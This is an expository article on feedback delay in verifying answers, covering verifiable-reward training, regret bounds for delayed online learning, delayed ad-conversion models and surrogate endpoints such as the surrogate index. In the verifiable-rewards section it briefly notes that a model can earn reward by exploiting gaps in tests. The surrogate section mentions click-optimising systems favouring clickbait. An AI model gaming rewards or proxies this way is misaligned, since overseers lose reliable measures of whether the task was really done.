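# Feedback delay as a dimension of verifiability

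## What feedback delay is and how it differs from the cost of a check

Feedback delay is the calendar time between giving an answer and the first moment someone can learn whether it was correct and use that knowledge. It is one of several things that make an answer hard to verify. Writers on AI often merge it with another, the checking cost, which is the labour, money or computation a check takes once it can be run. A check that costs little can have a short delay or a long one. The proof assistant Lean, which accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows by the rules, usually returns its verdict in seconds or minutes at almost no cost. Checking a forecast about an election two years away also costs almost nothing, since it only takes reading the result in a newspaper, but nobody can do it today, whatever they are willing to spend.

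The difference has practical weight because some of the most successful methods of training AI systems rely on checks that a computer can run at once, while people also ask those systems about investments, treatments and policies whose results arrive years later. Delay and checking cost can vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Short delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Low checking cost** | A proof assistant accepts or rejects a formal proof | An election two years away settles a forecast |
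| **High checking cost** | A fact-checker goes through every claim in a long essay | Economists survey thousands of households to find out what a welfare reform did over ten years |

Placing a drug trial in the bottom right corner takes some care, because the cost of producing an outcome is separate from the cost of reading it. Reading the result for one patient can be very cheap. *Swedish guidelines for registry-based randomized clinical trials* (Nyberg and Hedman, 2019) describes a system in which the population registry has to receive notice of a death within 48 hours, and a trial's data set can pick it up automatically. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) reports that TASTE, a mostly Swedish trial of sucking out the clot during treatment of a heart attack, took all its outcomes from national registries and needed no extra work to collect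 them. The money goes on finding patients, assigning them at random and treating them. An election takes place whether or not anybody has forecast it, but nobody learns what a drug does to survival until somebody pays to give it to some patients and withhold it from others like them. A trial can therefore combine an expensive outcome with a long wait and a trivial final reading.

### The wait inside "verifiability"

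In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argued that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He broke verifiability down into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
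4. Low noise: the verdict follows the quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem.

"Fast to verify" covers both how long a check takes and how long one has to wait before it can start. Wei's examples of tasks that can take longer to verify than to propose include fact-checking an essay and finding out whether a diet of only bison and broccoli is good for a population. Adding people speeds up the fact-checking but does not shorten the wait for the diet's long-term effects.

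The election forecast meets most of the criteria on the same list. Everyone will agree on who won, one reading of the result settles any number of forecasts, and a score can rank them. A single result is a noisy guide to a forecaster's skill, but the only other criterion the forecast fails is speed, because of the wait. Andrej Karpathy's shorter list, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, requires a training environment to be resettable, efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable. It doesn't list delay separately either, though a two-year wait would presumably count as inefficiency.

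Some papers equate slow checks with expensive ones. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes unit tests and mathematical solvers as low-cost and high-speed, and human annotators and large AI judges as expensive and slow. That grouping fits these examples but not the election, where the check costs little but has to wait for the result.

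Research on data streams, where a model classifies a constant flow of cases such as card payments, calls this wait verification latency. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) defines it as the time between a case's arrival and the arrival of its true label. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the example of a payment that a bank can confirm as fraudulent only after weeks. The definition doesn't specify what causes the wait, but what can be done about it depends on the cause. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) finds that accuracy drops significantly when a model learns only from labels that come late, and attributes the delay to slow and costly annotation. More annotators would shorten that kind of delay, but not the wait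 for an election result.

### Four parts of a delay

Up to four things have to happen before an answer yields usable feedback: the outcome has to occur, enough cases have to accumulate, someone has to notice, and someone has to report the result to whoever can learn from it. These steps overlap in practice, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of their lengths.

Spending more does least to shorten the wait for the outcome to occur. A laboratory can sometimes speed up wear or ageing, and an early measurement can serve as a surrogate for the later outcome, but nobody can observe in two years what happens to patients over five. Parallel work does not help either, because following a thousand patients for one year does not show what happens to any of them in the fifth year.

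Accumulation responds to money much better. A single death says little about a treatment, so trial designers work out how many deaths they need. As *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* explains, that number depends on the size of the effect they expect, the split of patients between groups and the risks of error they accept. It does not depend on how long they follow the patients. For two equal groups the standard approximation is

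deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

where HR, the hazard ratio, is the death rate with the treatment divided by the death rate without it, and the two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The designers of a trial of nutritional therapy after hospital discharge, in *Design and rationale of the EFFORTII project*, assumed a ratio of 0.7. The formula then gives 247 deaths, which is the number they set. Expecting one patient in five to die each year under usual care, they planned for at least 802 patients and three years.

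A trial with more patients would record those deaths sooner. In TASTE, doctors could check each patient's survival after 30 days, but enrolling 7,244 patients took nearly three years, so accumulation accounted for almost all of the delay. The RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments, whose main outcome was death within 28 days, enrolled patients at up to 185 hospitals in the United Kingdom. According to Buccheri and colleagues, it had randomised more than 48,000 people by April 2023 and delivered 13 results that changed medical practice. Adding patients can't shorten the delay indefinitely, because a trial large enough to collect 247 deaths in its first month would measure only the treatment's effect within that month.

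Sometimes an outcome exists long before anyone knows about it. For example, a faulty software change is faulty from the day a programmer makes it. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites work by Cabral, Minku and colleagues in which finding the fault took from one day to over eleven years, with medians typically around 90 days or less. More testers and better monitoring shorten the time it takes to find a fault.

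Public health authorities measure noticing and reporting separately. Their 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first response. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* covers 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Detection took a median of six days and at most 157, while notification took a median of zero days and at most 24. Health services in these countries missed the detection target more often than the notification target. In Thailand, they missed the notification target more often. Staff there detected 85% of 1,435 events in 2024 and the first half of 2025 on time but reported only 73% on time, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. Automatic alerts and duties to report can cut the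 reporting lag to almost nothing, as the Swedish death registrations show.

### Late, noisy and never

Feedback can be delayed without being noisy. Astronomers can predict an eclipse sixty years ahead, and a single observation on that date will settle whether they were right. The result of a die roll is immediate, but one roll reveals almost nothing about whether one in six was the right probability. Noise may lengthen a delay, because more cases are needed and collecting them can take time. Rarity does the same, because failures that seldom happen leave long gaps between cases. But when each outcome is immediate, as with a die, someone can start collecting more cases right away.

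Other questions never resolve. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) classifies latency as null, intermediate or extreme, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) classifies it as immediate, delayed or infinite. "Extreme" and "infinite" both mean that the true label never comes. One common source of missing labels, which Prati and de Faria point to, is that a lender who turns down an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Questions of taste also never resolve if people never come to agree on them.

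During the wait for feedback, there is no way to tell whether it will come late or never. Software researchers conventionally label a change as clean in the training data if no defect is known after a fixed period. Cabral and colleagues considered 90 days a good compromise. A change whose defect surfaces in the second year, or the eleventh, will already have entered the training data with the wrong label.

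### Rewards that a program can compute

Delay matters for training because of a method that works well in mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains the idea in plain terms: where nobody can easily demonstrate the right path to an answer but a program can check the answer, developers let the model try its own paths and push it towards those that end in correct answers. Typically the model makes several attempts at a question, a checker gives each attempt a reward, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that the better attempts become more likely. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), with the sign turned round, training maximises

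average of verify(y, y\*) − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

Here y is the model's answer and y\* is the known correct one. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. The checker may be a set of tests for code, or Lean for a proof. A model can still get a reward without solving the task, for instance by exploiting gaps in the tests.

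The formula needs y\* at the moment of the update. A competition problem has y\* in its answer key, but y\* for a 2028 election does not exist yet, and a cheaper checker would not change that. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as depending on immediate verification and extends it by giving the reward only at resolution, when the outcome is known and someone can score the forecast. The time from forecast to outcome is called the horizon.

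A forecast is usually a probability, so it can't be rewarded simply as right or wrong. Forecasters use proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score for stating one's true belief. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance. If the candidate wins, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if she loses it is 0.7² = 0.49. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% therefore expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming 90% instead would worsen the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Turtel and colleagues train with another proper rule, the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened and penalizes confident mistakes more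 heavily. A computer can calculate either score instantly once the outcome is known.

### Whether delay is only another cost

Waiting has a price, and one could argue that delay is therefore just one more item in the cost of a check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build this view into an economic model. In it,

cost to verify = w × t / S

where t is the time until the truth about an outcome reveals itself, S is the human verifier's stock of experience and w is the verifier's wage, which rises with experience. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, a bad venture capital investment after years. The investor may spend few hours on active checking but stays liable for as long as a mistake could lie undetected, and the model charges for that whole period. When the charge exceeds the budget for checking a task, the task counts as unverifiable.

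Investors do put a price on waiting. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* reports an estimate that each year cut from a new therapy's path to market raises investment in research and development by between 7 and 23 percent. That price may be all someone needs to decide whether to fund a project or what to charge for insuring it.

Someone who has to learn from the outcome, or correct a mistake before repeating it, needs the result soon enough to use it. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, a bigger budget makes more tasks worth verifying but does not change the feedback delay, t. The model lets experience shorten the effective wait, on the grounds that a seasoned expert can intuit how a long task will turn out. But that intuition is a forecast, and nobody will know whether it was right until the outcome arrives.

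Computer hardware has a similar asymmetry between bandwidth and latency. In a 2004 article in Communications of the ACM, David Patterson compared processors, memory, networks and disks and found that latency improves by a factor of no more than 1.2 to 1.4 in the time bandwidth takes to double. He noted that adding components in parallel multiplies bandwidth but does not improve latency. Similarly, a learner can collect a million scores from the 2028 election instead of one, but they all arrive the morning after it. Delay limits learning most when each attempt has to build on the result of the previous one. A two-second check allows up to 43,200 such attempts in a day, while a two-year wait allows five in a decade.

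The objection does hold when money can shorten the wait. If the wait is for annotators, more patients, someone to notice or a form to reach the right office, delay behaves much like any other cost. Better answers can also shorten the delay. By the formula above, a trial of a treatment that cut the death rate by 70% would need 22 deaths to show that it worked, against 247 for one that cut it by 30%. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes this point about medicine in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argues that much of the slowness of trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, and notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months.

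Teslo doubts that better drugs will shorten trials that much. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7% of final-stage trials, against an average of about 57.8%, because researchers can use an unusually good rat model to predict which ones will work. Those trials still follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years while fractures accumulate, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The two positions are partly compatible, because a trial of a more effective drug needs fewer fractures to show that it works, but greater confidence in a drug beforehand doesn't reduce the number needed. Amodei also accepts that, regardless of money or talent, an "irreducible" number of experiments must be run one after another, each with its own latency. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten, but is very sceptical that it could fit 100 into one.

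## Mathematical results on learning from late feedback

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies how a learner makes repeated decisions while results come in. In the standard model, the learner picks one of N options each round, such as one of ten forecasting methods, and then suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The model assumes that checking a result requires no resources and that the result is exact whenever it arrives. Theorists can therefore vary the delay while holding everything else fixed, which is hard to do with real data.

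Theorists judge the learner by its regret:

regret = total loss of the options chosen − total loss of the best single option in hindsight

A regret of 34 after 1,000 rounds means the learner lost 34 units more than it would have by using the best of the ten methods throughout. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average excess loss per round shrinks towards zero.

When feedback is immediate, a simple method achieves this. It gives every option a weight, cuts the weight whenever the option does badly, and picks at random in proportion to the weights. With well-chosen cuts, its expected regret over T rounds with N options is at most √(T ln(N)/2), whatever the sequence of losses. For 1,000 rounds and ten options, the bound is about 34.

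### What a wait adds to regret

Now suppose that each result arrives d rounds late. Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, showed that the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret is to run d + 1 separate copies of a good learner in rotation. With a delay of 99 rounds, one copy handles rounds 1, 101, 201 and so on, the next handles rounds 2, 102, 202, and there are a hundred copies in all. By the time a copy's turn comes round again, the result of its previous turn has arrived, so no copy ever experiences a delay. But each copy plays only ten of the 1,000 rounds, and its regret can be as high as √(10 ln(10)/2), or about 3.4. A hundred copies together can reach about 339. In general

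regret ≤ (d + 1) × √(T/(d + 1) × ln(N)/2) = √((d + 1) T ln(N)/2)

so a delay of 99 rounds makes the guarantee ten times worse.

In the worst case, no method does much better than running a hundred copies that share nothing. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) points to sequences in which the losses change only once every d + 1 rounds. The learner then finishes each block of 100 rounds before it sees any result from that block, and the 1,000 rounds contain only ten separate pieces of information. The same paper extends the method to irregular delays by starting a new copy whenever all the existing ones are waiting for results. Performance then depends on the largest number of results outstanding at any one time.

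Delay does much less harm when outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, as when every patient has the same unknown chance of responding to a drug. A result from January is as informative about the drug as one from last week. Joulani and colleagues store late results in a queue for each option and feed them to an ordinary algorithm as if they had just come in. The only extra regret comes from choices made during the wait. Suppose two drugs work in 60% and 50% of patients, and a hospital is never waiting for more than 99 results. The delay then adds at most 0.1 × 99, or about ten, treatment failures, whether the hospital treats a thousand patients or a million. With worst-case losses, the delay makes the guarantee ten times worse at any length, raising it from 34 to 339 over a thousand rounds and from 1,070 to about 10,700 over a million.

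Delay adds to regret in stochastic problems, where chance generates the outcomes, and multiplies it in adversarial problems, where the losses may follow any sequence. Joulani and colleagues note that their proof that the multiplication is unavoidable covers only learners who see how every option would have done. It does not cover what theorists call bandit problems, after the slot machine, in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chose, as a doctor usually sees only what happened under the treatment she chose.

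Three years later, *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single learner can do better than rotating copies in adversarial bandits by using each result as soon as it arrives and changing its choices only slowly. With K options, rotating copies gives regret of order √((d + 1)KT). Apart from logarithmic factors, the single learner's regret is of order √((K + d)T), which is the best achievable. For ten options, 1,000 rounds and a delay of 99, the first expression is 1,000, which guarantees nothing because a learner can't lose more than 1,000 in 1,000 rounds. The second is about 330, compared with 100 when there is no delay.

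The strongest recent bounds improve on earlier ones mainly when delays are uneven. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, study a learner that chooses from a continuous range, such as a price, and sees only the loss from the value it chose. They split regret into a term for learning, present even without delay, and a term for how far the learner's choices drift while results are outstanding. Delay now adds regret on the order of the square root of the total delay across all rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, if one result takes all 1,000 to arrive and the rest arrive immediately, the delay term falls from about 100 under earlier bounds to about 32. If every result is 99 rounds late, the term is about 315 under both the old and new bounds, and the lower bounds that follow from Weinberger and Ordentlich's work rule out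 a substantial improvement.

Estimating the missing results can reduce the regret that delay adds. Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay*, studied forecasts of temperature and rainfall two to six weeks ahead. Forecasters who issue these twice a month make only 26 a year, and several go out before the first result arrives. With a delay of two rounds, rotating among three copies of a learner would give each copy fewer than nine results a year. Flaspohler and colleagues instead train one learner on every result and give it a "hint", which is an estimate of the losses not yet observed. Good hints considerably reduce the regret due to delay, and even with bad hints total regret remains of order √((d + 1)T). Temporal-difference learning also uses estimates in place of missing results, by training a model on its own later predictions.

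### Labels and learning cycles

The d in these formulas counts decisions, not days. Someone who makes a forecast every day and waits five years for each result has about 1,825 results outstanding, while someone who makes one forecast every five years has none when the next falls due. Yet the interleaving bound promises both the same average performance. Dividing it by T gives

average regret per round ≤ √(ln(N) / 2C), where C = T/(d + 1)

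and C is the number of times the learner can decide, see the result and revise before the next attempt. In ten years a one-day delay allows about 3,650 such cycles, and the bound for ten options is 0.018 per forecast. A five-year delay allows two cycles, however many forecasts run in parallel, and the bound is 0.76. Picking options blindly can't cost more than 0.9.

That guarantee covers the worst possible sequence of outcomes. If the outcomes are independent and their distribution doesn't change, the number of labels matters more than the number of feedback cycles. A thousand independent forecasts that resolve on the same day can identify the best of ten methods about as well as a thousand that resolve one after another. Running forecasts in parallel therefore helps to the extent that their outcomes are independent.

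Outcomes that share a shock are not independent. Suppose someone forecasts unemployment in 1,000 towns for the same year. A recession would push most of the results in one direction, and a method that happened to be pessimistic that year would look brilliant in town after town. If every pair among m outcomes has correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 towns count for about ten, and adding more towns can never push the number above ten. The blocks in the worst-case sequence above correspond to a correlation of 1, so that 100 outcomes count as one. The remedy is to collect outcomes from different years, which means waiting.

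When each test should depend on the result of the last, even independent labels are a poor substitute for more rounds of feedback. Suppose a chemist is looking for the lowest effective dose among 1,024 levels, and each test takes a year and shows without error whether one dose works. By halving the range each time, she finds the answer with ten tests in ten years. If she has only two years, she can test 31 evenly spaced doses in the first year and the 31 doses between the highest that failed and the lowest that worked in the second, for a total of 62 tests. If she has only one year, she needs 1,023 tests. She can replace years with parallel tests because she knows in advance which tests might be useful. Nobody can list in advance all the redesigns that an unexpected side effect might suggest, so running more tests in parallel does not help much in that case.

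### Early results as a biased sample

Joulani and colleagues assume in their stochastic results that the length of the delay does not depend on the outcome. Many ordinary forecasting questions violate this assumption. Suppose that of 1,000 questions of the form "will it happen within a year?", 200 resolve yes, spread evenly over the year. After three months, 50 questions have resolved, all of them yes, because a question can't resolve no until the year ends. The 800 noes all arrive on the last day.

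A learner that trains on questions as they resolve would therefore learn to predict that every event happens. More questions would not correct this error as they would average out noise, since 100,000 questions would yield 5,000 early results, again all yes. The early labels are all correct, so the error does not come from the checks.

Counting the unresolved questions as "no" produces the opposite error. After three months, the learner would see 50 yeses among 1,000 questions and estimate the chance at 5% instead of 20%.

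Online advertisers face this problem constantly, because they want to know which clicks on an advertisement will lead to a purchase (a "conversion"). Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, notes that a purchase can follow up to a month later. His solution is to estimate two things together: the probability p that a user will ever buy and the typical time a buyer takes. In the notation of Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, who set the model out in full, buyers act at a rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ. The two kinds of observation then have these likelihoods:

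purchase after a delay of t: p × λe^(−λt)

no purchase so far, click of age a: (1 − p) + p × e^(−λa)

The lower line adds the probability that the user will never buy to the probability that the user will buy but has not done so yet. Fitting the model means using what the advertiser knows about each user and website to find the values of p and λ that make the whole record most probable. Suppose 20% of users eventually buy and buyers take ten days on average. A user who has bought nothing after three days still has a 16% chance of buying, so the lack of a purchase is only weak evidence that the user never will. After 30 days the chance is about 1%, and the model treats the click as one that led to no purchase.

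This fit is slow on large data sets. Safari and colleagues propose a faster method, which counts every pending case as a no and then divides the resulting estimate by the share of purchases that should have arrived given the age of the cases. For the 1,000 questions, a quarter of the yeses should have arrived within three months, so the estimate of 5% is divided by 1/4 to give 20%.

Both methods depend on knowing how long outcomes take, which is hard to estimate from early data. Fifty yeses in three months are as consistent with a 20% chance spread over the year as with a 5% chance of something that happens within three months or not at all. Safari and colleagues warn that estimates of the delay can be quite biased when most cases are still pending. At Google, Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) report in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*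 that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard formula and can change over time. An advertiser can check its delay model against last month's clicks, but for a ten-year outcome, the newest complete set of cases is already ten years old.

A pending case also carries some information. Among the 1,000 questions, the chance that an open one will end in yes falls from 20% at the start to 16% after three months and 6% after nine. Where yes is the usual answer, waiting can make the open cases harder to predict. If 90% of the questions end in yes at an even pace, then after nine months 325 are still open and 225 of those will end in yes. That is 69%, which is closer to 50% than the 90% at the start. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives a general measure of this effect. When waiting makes open cases harder to predict, a data set with pending labels is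 less informative than its share of resolved cases suggests. Gaikwad's positive guarantees assume that the learner already knows the chance of a yes among pending cases. How to estimate that chance from incomplete data remains an open problem.

### Staleness

Waiting until every case has resolved avoids the bias, but by then both the model and the world have changed. In a widely used data set from the advertising company Criteo, 58.7% of purchases come within a day of the click and the rest are spread over a month, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022). A model that waits 30 days for true labels makes badly outdated predictions, while one that uses labels at once picks up the biases described above. *Generalized Delayed Feedback Model* (2022) adds that the delay does more harm the faster the market changes. Advertisers still had to choose between fresh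 labels and correct ones in January 2026, when *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) reviewed their methods. Gaikwad proves that a moderate waiting window can do better than taking labels immediately when the period for collecting data is fixed.

A late result concerns an answer from an earlier version of the model. The current version may no longer give that answer, or may give it for different reasons, so the result is a less direct guide to what to change. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues address this by making the learner change slowly. Their analysis limits the step size to 1/(Ke(d + 1)), where K is the number of options, d is the delay in rounds and e is about 2.72, so that no option's probability can grow by more than a factor of e during one wait. With ten options, the limit is about 1/27 without delay and 1/2,718 with a delay of 99 rounds.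 This hundredfold cut keeps old results relevant, but it also makes the learner react more slowly to all feedback.

Slower steps don't help when the world changes. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that a right answer stops being right. A one-day-old label then has a 99.9% chance of still being right, and a five-year-old label has a 33% chance. Collecting more five-year-old labels would give a more precise estimate of what was right five years ago, but it wouldn't show what has changed since.

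Low regret can conceal this failure, because regret is measured against the best single option over the whole period. If one option is always right for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and always wrong afterwards, and the only other option does the reverse, each loses 500. A learner that also loses 500 has no regret, although switching halfway would have avoided every loss. With a long delay, the feedback showing that it was time to switch may arrive after the best option has changed again.

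### Assumptions that real domains break

Several of these results require the length of the delay to be independent of the learner's choices. In medicine, the choice of treatment often affects the delay. When the outcome is death, an effective treatment postpones the events used to evaluate it, so a learner that counts only completed cases sees the failures first.

The bounds also become weak or meaningless if results never arrive. Joulani and colleagues allow occasional very long delays, but only if the average delay is finite. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) removes the limit on delays and proves that, in a stochastic setting, the learner eventually converges, a much weaker guarantee than a bound on regret after 1,000 rounds. Ryabchenko and colleagues show that a learner can skip a few exceptionally late results without increasing its regret much.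 This gives some support to developers who discard late questions in live training, but discarding them still causes bias if late questions tend to have different answers from early ones.

Ryabchenko and colleagues and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues both make another common assumption, that the sequence of losses is fixed in advance, whatever the learner does. This is reasonable for weather forecasts. But a welfare reform changes how people behave, and a central bank's forecast can move the prices it predicts, so the best option in hindsight might have led to different outcomes if someone had chosen it.

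Finally, the theory assumes that the loss from any one decision is limited and that the learner can continue after a mistake. In the drug example, late results lead to about ten extra treatment failures because each mistake affects one patient and the hospital can switch drugs for the next. But if a city builds 99 more bridges to a faulty design before the first one cracks, it still has to repair or replace all of them after discovering the fault.

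## Proposals for scoring an answer before its outcome is known

When an outcome takes too long to arrive, an answer has to be scored against a substitute that is available sooner. Researchers have proposed early measurements, the forecaster's own later forecasts, other people's forecasts, and reviews of the reasoning behind the answer. Another proposal is to train AI systems on tasks with quick feedback and hope that the skill carries over to tasks with slow feedback. These proposals all depend on a link between the substitute and the real outcome, and checking that link can take as long as waiting for the outcome.

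### Early measurements

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set a strict condition for calling an early measurement, such as whether a tumour shrinks, a surrogate for a later outcome such as survival: a valid test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, this means that the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole connection with the outcome:

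outcome ⊥ treatment | surrogate

The practical version of Prentice's definition requires that, among patients with the same surrogate reading, knowing who received the treatment does not help predict who will survive. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that this version is equivalent to the definition only for outcomes with two values, such as alive or dead.

Suppose a cancer drug shrinks tumours in 60% of patients within six months, compared with 30% of patients without it. Whether or not they took the drug, half of the patients whose tumours shrink are alive after five years, compared with 20% of the rest. The criterion then holds, and the early results imply a five-year survival rate of 38% with the drug (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%) and 29% without it. Now suppose the drug also damages the heart and causes 15 extra deaths per 100 patients. Tumours still shrink twice as often, but survival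 with the drug falls to 23%, below the 29% without it. Some heart drugs failed in a similar way, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats but raised the death rate.

Checking the criterion requires a trial that has already run long enough to record survival, and a pass with one drug is weak evidence that the criterion holds for another drug with different side effects. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial protocols, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

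A single measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They use a recent experiment, in which only the early results are in, and an older data set that records both early results and long-term outcomes but not who received the treatment. The older data show how to predict the long-term outcome from the early results. That prediction is the surrogate index, and the treatment's effect on the index serves as the estimate of its long-term effect. In the simplest, linear case

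long-term effect = sum over early measurements of (weight in the old data × effect in the experiment)

For example, suppose smaller classes raise pupils' mathematics scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. Among earlier pupils, each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The index then predicts that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points, years before the pupils can graduate.

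The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold:

1. Unconfoundedness: no hidden factor affects both who receives the treatment and how they fare. Random assignment takes care of this.
2. Surrogacy: the early measurements together meet Prentice's condition.
3. Comparability: people with the same early measurements and the same background have the same long-term prospects in the old data as in the new experiment.

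Surrogacy fails if smaller classes also build perseverance, which helps pupils graduate but isn't measured by the tests. Comparability fails if the tests have become easier since the earlier pupils took them. Neither failure can be detected from the data used to build the index, because they include nobody whose treatment and long-term outcome are both recorded.

Surrogacy can fail even when the treatment works entirely through the early measurements. People who like a streaming service tend to watch more and to stay subscribed, so old data exaggerate how much extra viewing improves retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an index built on such data overestimates long-term effects, and that a change may even raise short-term engagement while reducing long-term retention.

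Athey and colleagues tested their method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Its evaluators had assigned people to it at random, and researchers had nine years of data on their employment. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results for 5,445 people in Riverside and tried to predict them from early results. They learned the weights from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The true effect in Riverside was a 6.4 percentage point rise in average employment over the nine years.

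| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect faded over time, so anyone who assumed after six quarters that it would last would have overestimated it by almost a factor of two. After the same six quarters, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result.

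Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions, since they had the hidden data. With six quarters of early results, surrogacy looked reasonable, because the programme changed long-term employment by only 0.4 points among people with the same early record, a difference that could easily be chance. Comparability failed, because long-term employment in Riverside was 1.1 points lower than among otherwise similar people elsewhere, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate may have held up anyway because a gap shared by everyone in Riverside cancels out when one compares participants with non-participants there.

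The estimate depends mostly on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data are consistent with any long-term effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so they can't show whether the programme helped. Researchers know that six quarters were enough only because someone collected data for nine years. Had data collection stopped after one quarter, the index would have given an estimate of 1.1 points, and nothing in the early data would have shown that this was far too low. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies. Researchers evaluating a new job training programme could then rely on long-term data that others have already collected, as long as the programme resembles the earlier ones closely enough.

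Other tests have given more mixed results. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied the method to nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. On average it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, which they attribute to missing surrogates and to bias in the predictive model. They found no sign that the bias was smaller when the early measurements predicted the outcome more accurately in the old data, which is a reason not to judge a surrogate by its correlation with the outcome. The method's estimates were also more precise than those obtained by waiting for the actual long-term results, with standard errors about half as large on average, because the index filters out much of the random variation in people's later lives.

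*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared a surrogate index's predictions from 14 days of data with effects measured on day 63 in 200 experiments at Netflix. The statistical conclusions matched about 95% of the time. But the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results showed to be worth launching. Overall agreement is probably so high because most experiments show no clear effect at either date. The index also shortened the wait by only seven weeks.

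Surrogates become less reliable once someone selects actions for their effect on the surrogate. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses an index based on clicks to predict purchases. If the old data come from informative advertisements, clicks are correlated with purchases. Clickbait raises clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so the index will wrongly favour it. Adding time spent on the website to the index makes this error less likely. An AI system that learns from clicks searches for whatever raises them, so it is much more likely to weaken the link between surrogate and outcome than a single job training programme is.

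### Chained forecasts

For forecasts, there is a natural early measurement in the forecaster's own later opinion. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a family of methods in reinforcement learning, is built on this idea. Its update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, s′ is the situation one step later, r is any reward received in between, γ is a discount on the future and α sets the size of the correction. In an election forecast, V is the probability that a candidate will win, there is no reward along the way and no discount. The rule then moves each forecast part of the way towards the next one. If a model gives 60% in August and 70% in September, and α is 0.1, the estimate for an August like this one rises to 61%.

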